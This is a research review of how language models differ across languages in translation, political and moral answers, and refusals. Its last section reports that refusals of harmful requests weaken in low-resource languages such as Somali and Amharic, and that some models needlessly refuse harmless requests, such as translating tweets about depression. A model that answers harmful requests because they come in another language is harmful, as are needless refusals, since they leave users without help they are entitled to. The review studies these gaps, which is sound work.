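A model can keep an author's position and still get a low score. When the close version of the letter about Calle Mayor is the reference, the translation that reverses the writer's position gets a BLEU score of 91 out of 100, because it lacks only one word. The stiff translation keeps the position but gets less than half that score. If a model made the Socialists' speeches sound natural but occasionally dropped a "not", and made the United Left's speeches clumsy but accurate, the Socialists' speeches would get higher BLEU scores.

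A clumsy translation could still put a politician at a disadvantage, because readers may mistake awkward phrasing for muddled thinking. A party whose speeches are regularly translated worse than others' may seem less competent abroad. The study did not test whether speeches lose persuasive effect in this way.

To find out whether the models also distorted the parties' positions, researchers would need to label the stance of each speech before and after translation, then run the stance tests separately for each party. They could check, for instance, whether the United Left's proposals come out closer to the political centre, since a model might replace an unusual demand with a more familiar one. *Comment mesurer les biais politiques des grands modèles de langue multilingues?* (Lerner, Cave and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that could help. It represents the political opinion in a text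 as a list of numbers, which would let researchers compare the opinions themselves instead of the quality of the wording.

### Words that connect an argument

*DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well models follow connected text in several languages, defines an explicit discourse connective as a word or phrase that signals a relation, such as contrast, between two pieces of text. Without a connective, the relation is implicit and the reader has to infer it.

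Readers can infer some relations between sentences more easily than others. In "There have been no accidents since. The council should not reopen it," most readers will supply the missing "so". They are less likely to supply "even so" between the points about lost trade and the safer street. Without it, the opening sentence could read as a complaint about the closure instead of a drawback the writer is willing to accept.

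A connective can also reveal the writer's opinion of something the reader knows nothing about. "She belongs to the Reform Club, but she is honest" implies that members of the club are usually dishonest. "She belongs to the Reform Club, so she is honest" implies the opposite. A translator who writes "and" in either sentence keeps both facts but removes the writer's opinion of the club. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests whether language models can make such inferences about unfamiliar things. It also cites a 2024 study by Miao and others in which models reasoned better about how the parts of a text were related when the text contained explicit connectives. If a translation drops a connective such as "even so", another model that summarizes the translation may therefore make further errors.

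Very little direct evidence shows how often language models drop or change connectives when they translate. The court interpreters Hale studied often dropped "well" from lawyers' questions, but this is a poor guide to how a model would treat "therefore" in an essay, because the interpreters were short of time and "well" expresses a speaker's attitude more than a step in an argument.

Counting connectives would not be a good test by itself, because a translator can properly keep the relation between two statements with a different sentence structure. For example, "Although the shops have lost trade, there have been no accidents" keeps the contrast without "even so". A better method would adapt one of *DiscoTrack*'s tasks, in which a model reads two pieces of text and chooses the connective that fits between them. Readers of the original and readers of the translation could each choose between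 "but", "because", "so" and "no connection" for the same pair of statements. If most Spanish readers chose "but" and most English readers chose "no connection", the translation would have lost the contrast.

### Model debates in six languages

The force of a longer argument also depends on whether the speaker keeps adding reasons or repeats the same ones. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, examined this repetition by having language models debate each other in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The models wrote their speeches directly in each language. Only the 71 motions, taken from the World Universities Debating Championship, and the instruction used in a later test were translated.

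GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 shared the eight turns of each debate. For a given motion, each model had the same role in all six languages, so a difference between languages could not come from a stronger model arguing a particular side.

Lai measured repetition in three steps.

1. Another model split each turn into one to four separate arguments.
2. A program turned the main claim of each argument into an embedding and compared it with every claim from earlier turns of the same debate. The argument's score was its similarity to the closest earlier claim, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.
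3. The average of these scores was the score for the turn.

If a turn contained two arguments whose closest earlier matches scored 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the turn would score 0.75.

Chinese debates scored higher for repetition than English ones, by 0.047, 0.053 and 0.047 with three different embedding programs. The gap appeared for all four models and was smallest for GPT-5.5 and largest for Mistral. The other four languages scored higher or lower than English depending on the embedding program, so there is no general pattern of more repetition outside English.

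Much of the Chinese gap may come from how it was measured. On 30 motions, Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, which reduced the gap from 0.047 to 0.009 with the main embedding program. Translation itself could have changed the scores, so Lai also translated the English debates into another language and back. The translated Chinese debates still scored 0.014 higher than these. The Chinese debates therefore seem slightly more repetitive in content, but most of the original gap came from the language of the text or from how the program represents it.

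A speaker who rebuts a claim has to return to it, so high similarity between arguments does not always mean needless repetition. Bilingual annotators labelled 200 pairs of arguments, and the similarity scores correlated with their labels at only about 0.2. Lai used the labels to interpret the scores for the whole set and estimates that substantive repetition was about 5 percentage points more common in Chinese, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 9 points.

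Asking the models to introduce a new argument, example or consequence in every turn lowered the scores in all six languages but did not significantly narrow the gap between Chinese and English. With this instruction, an LLM judge's ratings of engagement and of the quality of the final arguments rose significantly in English but not in Chinese.

The study is relevant to the choice between translating an argument and asking a model to write a new one, although it did not test translation. A Chinese newspaper that asks a model for a debate may get slightly fewer distinct arguments than an English newspaper would. Translating the English debate would keep the same arguments but could change a stance or drop a connective.

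### Whether translated arguments still persuade

People have rated the quality of translated arguments, and quality is related to persuasive effect but not the same as it. Toledo-Ronen and colleagues asked the people who judged stance in their experiment whether each argument was also of high quality. Quality ratings of the machine translations correlated with those of the English originals at 0.45 for German and 0.32 for Italian, far below the correlations for stance. In one example, machine translation into Spanish and back turned "Algorithmic trading results in unfair advantages" into "The algorithmic trading of results in unjust advantages", which keeps the stance but no longer makes sense.

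Toledo-Ronen and colleagues conclude that translation preserves an argument's quality less well than its stance. Their human translations cast some doubt on this, because they too had quality correlations of only 0.49 in German and 0.47 in Italian. The raters agreed weakly with one another about quality, so two groups rating the same English arguments might also have produced low correlations. The study did not test this. The gap between human and machine translation in Italian may be real, but the researchers calculated it only for arguments whose originals were clearly high or low in quality. There were probably fewer than 100 of these arguments, so chance could explain much of the gap.

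Ratings may also fail to show whether an argument persuades its readers, who can admire an essay without changing their minds. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) measured behaviour instead. People wrote advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund in English and Spanish, most of them with help from a language model. Other people then read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. The study also included advertisements written entirely by people and entirely by models.

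Donations hardly varied between kinds of advertisement, although there was moderate evidence that people writing alone raised less. If readers respond this weakly to differences in the text, an awkward translation might cost a charity very little. But the writers produced each advertisement separately in its own language, so the experiment could not show whether a translation raises as much as its original.

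It does show that beliefs about who wrote a text can matter. Spanish-speaking women who thought that a model had written the advertisement gave much less, although participants overall could not reliably tell which advertisements came from a model. A label saying "translated by AI" might therefore reduce donations even if the wording were perfect. An experiment on translation should give every version the same label, or test the label separately.

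Researchers can already measure changes of opinion within one language. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes Telegram conversations about questions such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat, and measures changes in people's opinions and confidence. All the conversations were in Hebrew, so they are evidence about persuasion but not translation.

There is little direct evidence on whether translated arguments persuade as well as their originals. Al Sharou and Moorkens (2024), in *Transitude*, describe a project on how machine-translated social media posts affect the way refugees in Ireland see society, and call it the first study of its kind. Their plan includes a collection of posts in which people have marked distortions of intention and sentiment.

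An experiment could give English readers Spanish opinion articles translated by either a professional or a model. The readers would state their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Comparing how much opinions changed in the two groups would show whether the model's translation persuades less than a good human one. Spanish readers could also read the originals, but a difference between them and the English readers might come from what people in each country already believe about the topic.

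The experiment would need to be large. Suppose the professional translation moves readers by an average of 8 points and the model's by 5, and individual readers' changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers would then need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need many articles, since a model might translate one badly and another well.

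## Whether a model gives the same moral and political answers in every language

When a model gives its own verdict on whether a law is fair or a friend behaved badly, there is no original text to check it against, so researchers can only compare the model's answers across languages. If its English and Korean answers differ, the model may have changed its verdict for no good reason, or it may have adapted sensibly to a different reader.

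### Whether the answers should match

The argument for consistency is short:

1. The same person asks a model the same question in two languages.
2. Nothing else that bears on the answer has changed.
3. The choice of language is not in itself a reason for a different moral or political verdict.
4. Therefore, the model should give the same verdict both times.

Most objections concern the second premise. The model usually has no information showing that the same person is asking. A question in Korean is more likely to come from Korea, where the laws and customs are different, so the language is some evidence of which ones apply. For example, whether it is rude to refuse a drink from your boss depends partly on where you work, so the language of the question is useful for answering it.

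The language of a question can also mislead a model about which country's rules the user needs. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. No prompt named a country. When also instructed to give a single answer, the models described American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern, whether their developers were American or Chinese. A student from Shanghai who asks in Chinese about her rights as a tenant in Boston could therefore get a fluent answer that describes Chinese law.

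Suppose 70% of the people who ask about unemployment benefits in Chinese live under mainland China's rules. A model that always answers with those rules will give the other 30% the wrong information without warning. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask where the user lives or state which country the answer covers.

Medical professionals disagree about whether a model should adapt its answers to the language of the question. In a survey reported in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of American respondents preferred adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The rest preferred consistency across languages.

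The objection is weaker for contested political questions. If a model knows that someone lives in Korea, it can infer which abortion law applies to her, but not whether that law is just. A model that gave speakers of each language the opinion most common among them would be following the majority rather than using evidence about the user.

### Holding the user fixed

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, separate the two cases by telling the model who is asking. If M(u, x, l) is the model's answer to user u, who asks question x in language l, the model is inconsistent when

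M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂)

for some pair of languages. The inequality refers to a difference in meaning, not wording.

In one example, a user who has said that he is British asks a question about literature, and the model answers "Shakespeare" in English but "Cervantes" in Spanish. "Cervantes" might be a reasonable guess at what a Spanish speaker wants if the user had said nothing about himself, but here the language of the question has overridden what he said.

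A consistent model can still ignore the user, so Resck and colleagues measure consistency and persona adherence (whether the answers fit the stated identity) separately. Here are three possible models answering the British user:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish | Consistent? | Fits the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Shakespeare | Shakespeare | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Shakespeare | Cervantes | No | Only in English |
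| Model C | Cervantes | Cervantes | Yes | No |

The test works only if the description of the user includes the facts that affect the answer. A British man who writes in Spanish may well live in Madrid, so his nationality would not be enough to determine which country's tenancy law applies. A researcher would also have to state where he lives.

### Swiss referendums in four languages

Switzerland offers a good test of political consistency because its citizens vote on the same national proposals in different languages. Each question already names the country and the law, so the language it is asked in gives the model little further information. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the government's official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021–2026 in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and told them to answer only yes or no. Using official texts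 reduced the risk that a poor translation would change the question.

The table shows the results for the eight models that gave enough answers to analyse.

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
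| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on only one of the 48 proposals, while Mistral changed its answer on half of them. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers.

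Part of that swing comes from missing answers. Mistral refused about 20 of the 48 Romansh questions (42%), so the 82% represents about 23 yes votes out of the other 28. Barmettler also counted an answer as a refusal if it was ambiguous or ran to several paragraphs. If every refusal had been a no, the yes rate would be 48%. Refusals could therefore account for about half of the 65-point swing, but Mistral would still have said yes nearly three times as often in Romansh as in German.

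The consistency figures also leave out refusals, which makes Mistral look more consistent. Where it refused in Romansh, its answers had to agree in only three languages instead of four, and agreement generally gets harder with each added language. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, found that consistency fell sharply as the number of languages rose, so a figure for four languages should not be compared with one for two.

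A model that nearly always says no will also look consistent. Grok and Qwen both scored 83.3%, but if Grok had voted at random in each language, with the same share of yes votes, its four answers would still have agreed about 61% of the time. For Qwen, the figure would be about 12%, so its score is much better evidence of a stable position.

GPT-5.4 may have scored well because it remembered the referendum results from its training data and repeated them in every language. Its German answers matched the actual result of 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but figures for this check were available for only two models, Command A and Llama, with only eight such votes each. Referendums that have not yet taken place would make a better test.

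The differences between Mistral's and Llama's German and French answers do not look like adaptation to Swiss voters. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently on Europe, welfare and the army. Barmettler checked whether the models' German and French answers differed most on the proposals that divided those cantons most. The correlation was −0.23, whereas adaptation would produce a positive one, and it was not significant. With 48 votes, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so it cannot rule out a modest match.

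Some of the changes might come from a bias towards the word "yes" or "no" in a particular language. Llama answered yes to 94% of the proposals in Italian, which is hard to explain as a political position. Researchers could check by rewording each question so that a yes meant rejecting the proposal. A model would then switch its answers if they reflected a real preference about the proposals and not just a bias towards *sì*.

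The vote titles stayed in German in all four versions, which may have made the answers more alike than they would be in a conversation held entirely in Italian or Romansh. All eight models are also older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

### How far political positions move

Larger surveys also find that language matters. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's arguments for a position from its arguments against, then used it to see which side the model's supposedly neutral passages resembled. Where these passages fell between the two sides depended on both language and model, but language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation.

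The models also tended to shift in similar ways: each model's pattern across languages and topics had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten. Switching to another company's model would therefore not remove the problem. But the classifiers worked on embeddings, and in the study of model debates, much of the gap between Chinese and English came from how an embedding program represented the text. Training a separate classifier for each language should reduce that error but may not remove it.

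Researchers disagree about whether language changes how models compare with one another. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) found that four or five of the ten pairwise rankings in English reversed in Spanish or French. Shuffling the models at random would reverse five on average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others. The pattern remained when they used independent translations of the questionnaire. *GYROval* (2026), which tested the cultural values of 11 models, also found that language shifted their scores, but the models' order stayed largely the same.

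Both results are possible if the models' positions are close together, since a small shift is enough to reverse the order of two models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) supports this explanation. Changing the language often moved a model's position on a political compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points, yet a model told to play a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the authoritarian right in the languages tested. So language may change which of two similar models looks more left-wing without making either model's answers conservative.

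Even a modest shift can matter to someone who reads only one of the answers. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, used equivalent Russian and Ukrainian prompts to request an analysis of a document from Ukrainian civil society. The two analyses differed substantially in ideological orientation and conclusions. The test covered only one document, but a Russian-speaking analyst would have had no sign that the Ukrainian prompt produced a different analysis.

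### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model may judge a dilemma differently in Chinese than in English because it interprets the story differently or because it reasons differently when writing in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

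Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. "Reasoning" means the explanation a model writes before its verdict, since the researchers could not control its internal computation. The table shows the percentage of storytellers that a hypothetical model condemned.

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 40% | 33% |
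| Chinese story | 37% | 28% |

An ordinary test would compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one and find a difference of 12 points. To find the effect of the story's language, Li and colleagues hold the reasoning language fixed and average the two differences:

input effect = (|37 − 40| + |28 − 33|) / 2 = 4 points.

For the effect of the reasoning language, they hold the story fixed:

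reasoning effect = (|33 − 40| + |28 − 37|) / 2 = 8 points.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share condemned by an average of 7.16 points, about twice the 3.46 points from changing the story language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34. When both languages changed from English to Chinese, most models became more lenient.

However, changing the reasoning language did not reverse more individual verdicts than changing the story language. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes reversed roughly equal numbers. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language reversed more for seven of the nine models. The reasoning language seems to have had twice the effect on the overall share because more of its reversals went in the same direction, while those caused by the story language largely cancelled out. A developer who wants to correct a general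 leniency should look at the reasoning language first, but for someone who wants the same verdict on her own dilemma in every language, the translation of her story matters at least as much.

It is less clear why reasoning in Chinese would make a model more lenient. The instruction described the model as a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, which changed the persona as well as the language, so the experiment does not meet the fixed-persona standard. Telling models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese explanations were also about a quarter as long, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, so some models may simply have reasoned less.

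Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among models that mostly followed it, the reasoning effect on the Chinese dilemmas was 1.62 times the input effect, rather than about twice. The effects also varied widely between models. Ernie's reasoning effect was more than 20 points, while both of Claude's effects were below three.

Li and colleagues also looked at which moral considerations, such as harm, equality or loyalty, predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations changed little between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models mostly became more or less harsh while keeping the same priorities, which should be easier to correct than a change of values. Li and colleagues compare this with people, who also tend to judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language, but the comparison may not help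 much because it is unclear which language would count as foreign to a model.

### Hidden context-dependency

For each set of dilemmas, Li and colleagues counted how many verdicts reversed when the reasoning language changed and how many reversed when the story language changed. They divided the first count by the second and called a model balanced if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2. Four of the nine models were balanced on the Reddit dilemmas but had ratios below 0.8 on the Chinese ones, where changing the story language reversed more verdicts. The researchers call this hidden context-dependency because a developer who tested only one set would miss it.

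The count of four depends heavily on the threshold chosen. GLM's ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73, which crossed the threshold. DeepSeek's fell further, from 1.13 to 0.86, but still counted as stable. It is safer to conclude that the balance often varies between sets of dilemmas than that exactly four models have a special weakness.

Culture is only one possible reason for the variation. The Reddit posts are mostly about families, while the Chinese dilemmas are mostly about institutions, and the two sets also differ in style. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need Chinese and American dilemmas about the same kinds of conflict.

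### Different verdicts, similar justifications

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that changes its verdict between languages is adopting the morals of each language's speakers. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English question sets, MoralExceptQA and ETHICS, and one Chinese set, CMoralEval, into the other languages. A fourth set, UniMoral, already existed in all six languages, with separate judgements from speakers of each.

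UniMoral provides the clearest test. If models adopted local morals, their Hindi answers should match the judgements of Hindi speakers about as well as their English answers match those of English speakers. The F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 here, were far apart:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models did not do best in Chinese on the Chinese questions either. Russian had the highest score there, at 0.51.

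Low scores in Hindi may have causes other than foreign moral values. Guessing would score about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions split about evenly between the two answers, so a score of 0.32 suggests a more basic problem, such as a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle Hindi better.

The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used an LLM judge to label the ethical theories in explanations written by Qwen3.5 27B. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics was more common. An expert labelled 40 of the explanations independently and mostly agreed with the judge.

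This only partly supports the contrast between verdicts and justifications, because the explanations came from one model and the verdicts from 13. The categories are also so broad that a model could change its reasons a great deal while keeping the same label. For example, "Lying to her spared everyone pain" and "Lying to her will cause more pain later" are both utilitarian, but they lead to opposite verdicts.

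The researchers then checked whether the models' choices followed the moral values that people in each language had reported on a questionnaire. The matches were few and inconsistent. Concern about harm did not significantly predict the choices in any language, and no value did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness had opposite effects in English and Spanish. A larger set of questions might reveal weaker links, but these results give little support to the idea that models change their choices to suit the speakers' values.

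Training on local text does not seem enough to produce local values. Farid and colleagues traced phrases in another model's answers back to its training data and found that most of the sources with a web address were in the same language as the answer. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared geopolitical bias in seven open-weight models before and after the later stages of training. They conclude that the bias begins in those stages and that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

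### Recognizing values in a text

Judging whether a text expresses acceptable values is a different task from answering a moral or political question. A model could recognize a one-sided answer about immigration in every language but still recommend different immigration policies in German and Thai.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, tested this ability with 4,750 pairs of questions and answers in 14 languages. Native speakers first classified each issue as one of consensus, with a recognized legal, scientific or ethical standard, or of pluralism, where reasonable views differ. An acceptable answer had to follow the standard on consensus issues, and to include the main perspectives and respect local law and feeling on pluralist ones.

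Given only a definition of acceptable values, GPT-5.2 correctly judged 83% of the Spanish answers and 57% of the Chinese ones. With a detailed checklist, Chinese became its best language, at 79%, and Spanish fell to 68%. Its poor result in Chinese was therefore not simply a failure to understand the language. The questions came from different websites in each language, so the gaps between languages partly reflect how difficult each set was.

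Chen and colleagues' distinction between consensus and pluralist issues could make consistency tests fairer. Researchers could require a model to give the same verdict in every language on a consensus issue, such as whether torture is acceptable, and to present the same range of views in every language on a pluralist issue.

### A naval crisis in English and Turkish

Models can also act differently on someone's behalf depending on the language. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play states and institutions in an invented maritime dispute resembling the one between Greece and Turkey. They played ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. Each model kept the same role and aims in both languages, so it had no obvious reason to be more aggressive in one than in the other.

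GPT-4o then rated how coercive each public statement was, from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages for four of the models.

| Model and role | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, resembling Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, resembling the United States | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1, an international council | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o, resembling Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 |

The first three differences were significant after a correction for the number of tests. Llama threatened more in Turkish, while Gemini and DeepSeek threatened less, so a government could not adjust for the language by assuming that every model is more hostile in Turkish.

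The experiment cannot show that these are stable traits of the models. Each model played only one role, so Llama's aggression may depend on playing Greece in Turkish. The models also responded to one another, so a threat from one could have provoked threats from the others. No human checked GPT-4o's ratings in this study, and GPT-4o may rate Turkish threats differently from English ones, although it did not rate all Turkish text as harsher.

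Mehmetcik suggests that better multilingual training made some models more restrained. He contrasts GPT-4o's result with an earlier study in which GPT-5.5 became much more coercive in Turkish, and credits the difference to OpenAI's improvements between the two. But GPT-4o is the older model, so the comparison shows, if anything, that the problem got worse.

### Training towards a consensus answer

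Resck and colleagues tried to make models more consistent by training them on their own most common answers. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages, with references to particular countries removed.

1. The model answers the same question in all eight languages.
2. The answer it gives in the most languages becomes the consensus, provided that at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it.
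3. In each language, the researchers pair the consensus answer with a rejected one. If the model disagreed with the consensus in that language, the rejected answer is the one it gave. Otherwise, it is usually another option chosen at random.
4. They adjust how often they use different questions, so that languages that often disagree do not dominate the training.
5. They train the model to make the consensus answer more likely than the rejected one, using all eight versions of a question together.

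Suppose a model is asked in eight languages which sport is the most popular, and it answers football in five, baseball in two and basketball in one. Football becomes the preferred answer in all eight, and the training pushes the model away from baseball and basketball in the three languages where it chose them.

The researchers measured consistency with a version of kappa that counts every invalid answer as a disagreement. They tested the models with and without a stated nationality. The last two columns show how often the answers fitted that nationality.

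| Model | κ, no persona: before | After | κ, with persona: before | After | Fits persona: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.409 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.473 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.618 | 0.664 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

Before the training, stating the user's nationality made the models' answers only slightly more consistent across languages. Guessing at an unknown user's nationality therefore does not explain most of the disagreement.

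The gains in consistency were 0.05–0.09 with a persona, where the definition of inconsistency applies. Resck and colleagues emphasize the gains of 0.07–0.10 without a persona, where a changed answer might be appropriate. Llama became more consistent but less responsive to the user, and its accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge fell from 69.8% to 62.0% for the countries in the training data. A softer version of the consensus rule recovered most of both losses.

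The main objection is that a consensus may impose the view of the majority, or of the language that supplied most of the training data. This method gives each language one vote, so English gets no extra weight for having more speakers. But all eight votes come from the same model, so they are not independent. If the model learned an American habit from English text and repeats it in Greek and Indonesian, the three languages agree only because their answers share one source.

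The results give some reason for concern, because American answers were up to 4.1 percentage points more common among the consensus answers than among the original model's. But after training, no country's share of a model's answers had changed by more than 1.2 points, so the models did not become noticeably more American. The questions were about everyday life, and the effect on moral or political questions might be different.

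Resck and colleagues warn that such training could suppress legitimate cultural differences. They recommend it only where a persona makes clear which culture the user expects, and advise developers to check afterwards whether any country's answers have become more common. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes factual questions, which have one correct answer everywhere, from cultural ones, which may not. It also warns that a method may produce agreement on questions like those in its training data without making the model more consistent in general.

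Mistral mostly voted no on the Swiss referendums in German, French and Italian, so a consensus of its answers across languages would usually be no. Training it towards that consensus would probably turn many of its Romansh yes votes into noes. Romansh speakers would then get the same answer as everyone else, but this would not show that no was the better vote.

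## Whether a model refuses the same requests in every language

A model can also be inconsistent by refusing to answer in one language, as Mistral did with many of the Swiss referendum questions in Romansh. A missed refusal is an answer to a request the model should have declined, such as one for help with fraud. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 made the opposite error, a needless refusal, when they declined to translate tweets about severe depression.

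A test has to count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless requests it refuses in each language. If it counted only the harmful requests answered, a model that refused everything in Latvian would get a perfect score in that language, even though it would be useless in Latvian.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

Models sometimes reply with nonsense or answer a different question, especially in languages with little training text. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor compliance, because the model doesn't decline the request or provide any of the help the user asked for.

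Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of two languages, with these invented results:

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful requests: answered | 5 | 10 |
| Harmful requests: off-topic reply | 0 | 30 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless requests: answered | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless requests: off-topic reply | 0 | 30 |

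The refusal rate for harmful requests in the second language depends on how the researcher handles the 30 off-topic replies. The rate is 90% if they count as refusals, 86% (60 out of 70) if the researcher leaves them out, and 60% if they have their own category.

Researchers have used three different rules for replies that don't engage with the request. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) counts them as refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats irrelevant and incoherent replies as missing data. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels irrelevant and incoherent replies separately.

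Labeling off-target replies separately is the most useful option, because a model that is harmless only because it misunderstands requests may not stay harmless. On one set of Amharic requests, Akinode and colleagues found that off-target replies fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with the newer Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

Even clear refusals are hard to count automatically. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a program that looks for typical opening phrases with judgements of the replies. The program counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, but the judged figure was 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to decline more conversationally, the program counted 7.0% and the judged figure was 11.5%. A list of phrases that works in English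 could miscount refusals in Thai and so create a false difference between the languages.

Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. In a test for needless refusals, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself declined another 6.2%. If such a filter worked badly in one language, retraining the model would not fix it. A filter can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Anthropic describes a filter for Claude Fable 5.1 that, on most interfaces, passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

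### Harmful requests in African languages

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages such as Zulu. Akinode and colleagues tested newer models in seven African languages. The table gives results for English and the average across six of those languages, as rounded percentages of harmful requests.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
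|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 78 | 63 | 16 | 17 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 80 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 43 | 14 | 33 | 5 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 54 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 72 | 79 | 23 | 9 | 5 | 12 |

On average, refusals fell by 15 points in the African languages, but harmful answers hardly increased. Off-target replies made up nearly all of the difference. Models differed widely, with Haiku giving more than twice as many harmful answers in these languages and Grok 4 giving fewer than half as many.

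Some of the "off-target" replies were probably evasions rather than misunderstandings, because Gemini gave them to 22% of the English requests and is unlikely to have misunderstood that many. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample of replies checked by three native speakers per language, the LLM judge agreed with the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found much larger drops in refusals with four small, older models. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 English requests but only 7% of the Somali ones, and Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 60%. These rates do not show how many of the other Somali replies were harmful rather than nonsensical, so they cannot establish how dangerous the models were in Somali.

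### Requests that would harm nobody

Researchers have measured needless refusals by language much less often. *PowerBench* comes close to doing so, although it does not label any refusal as needless. Martorell and colleagues wrote 768 requests, most of them about gaining power or taking it from someone, and sent them to 24 American and Chinese models in eight languages. In one group of requests, the user wants more power without taking it from anybody or using harmful or illegal means, so most refusals of these requests are probably needless.

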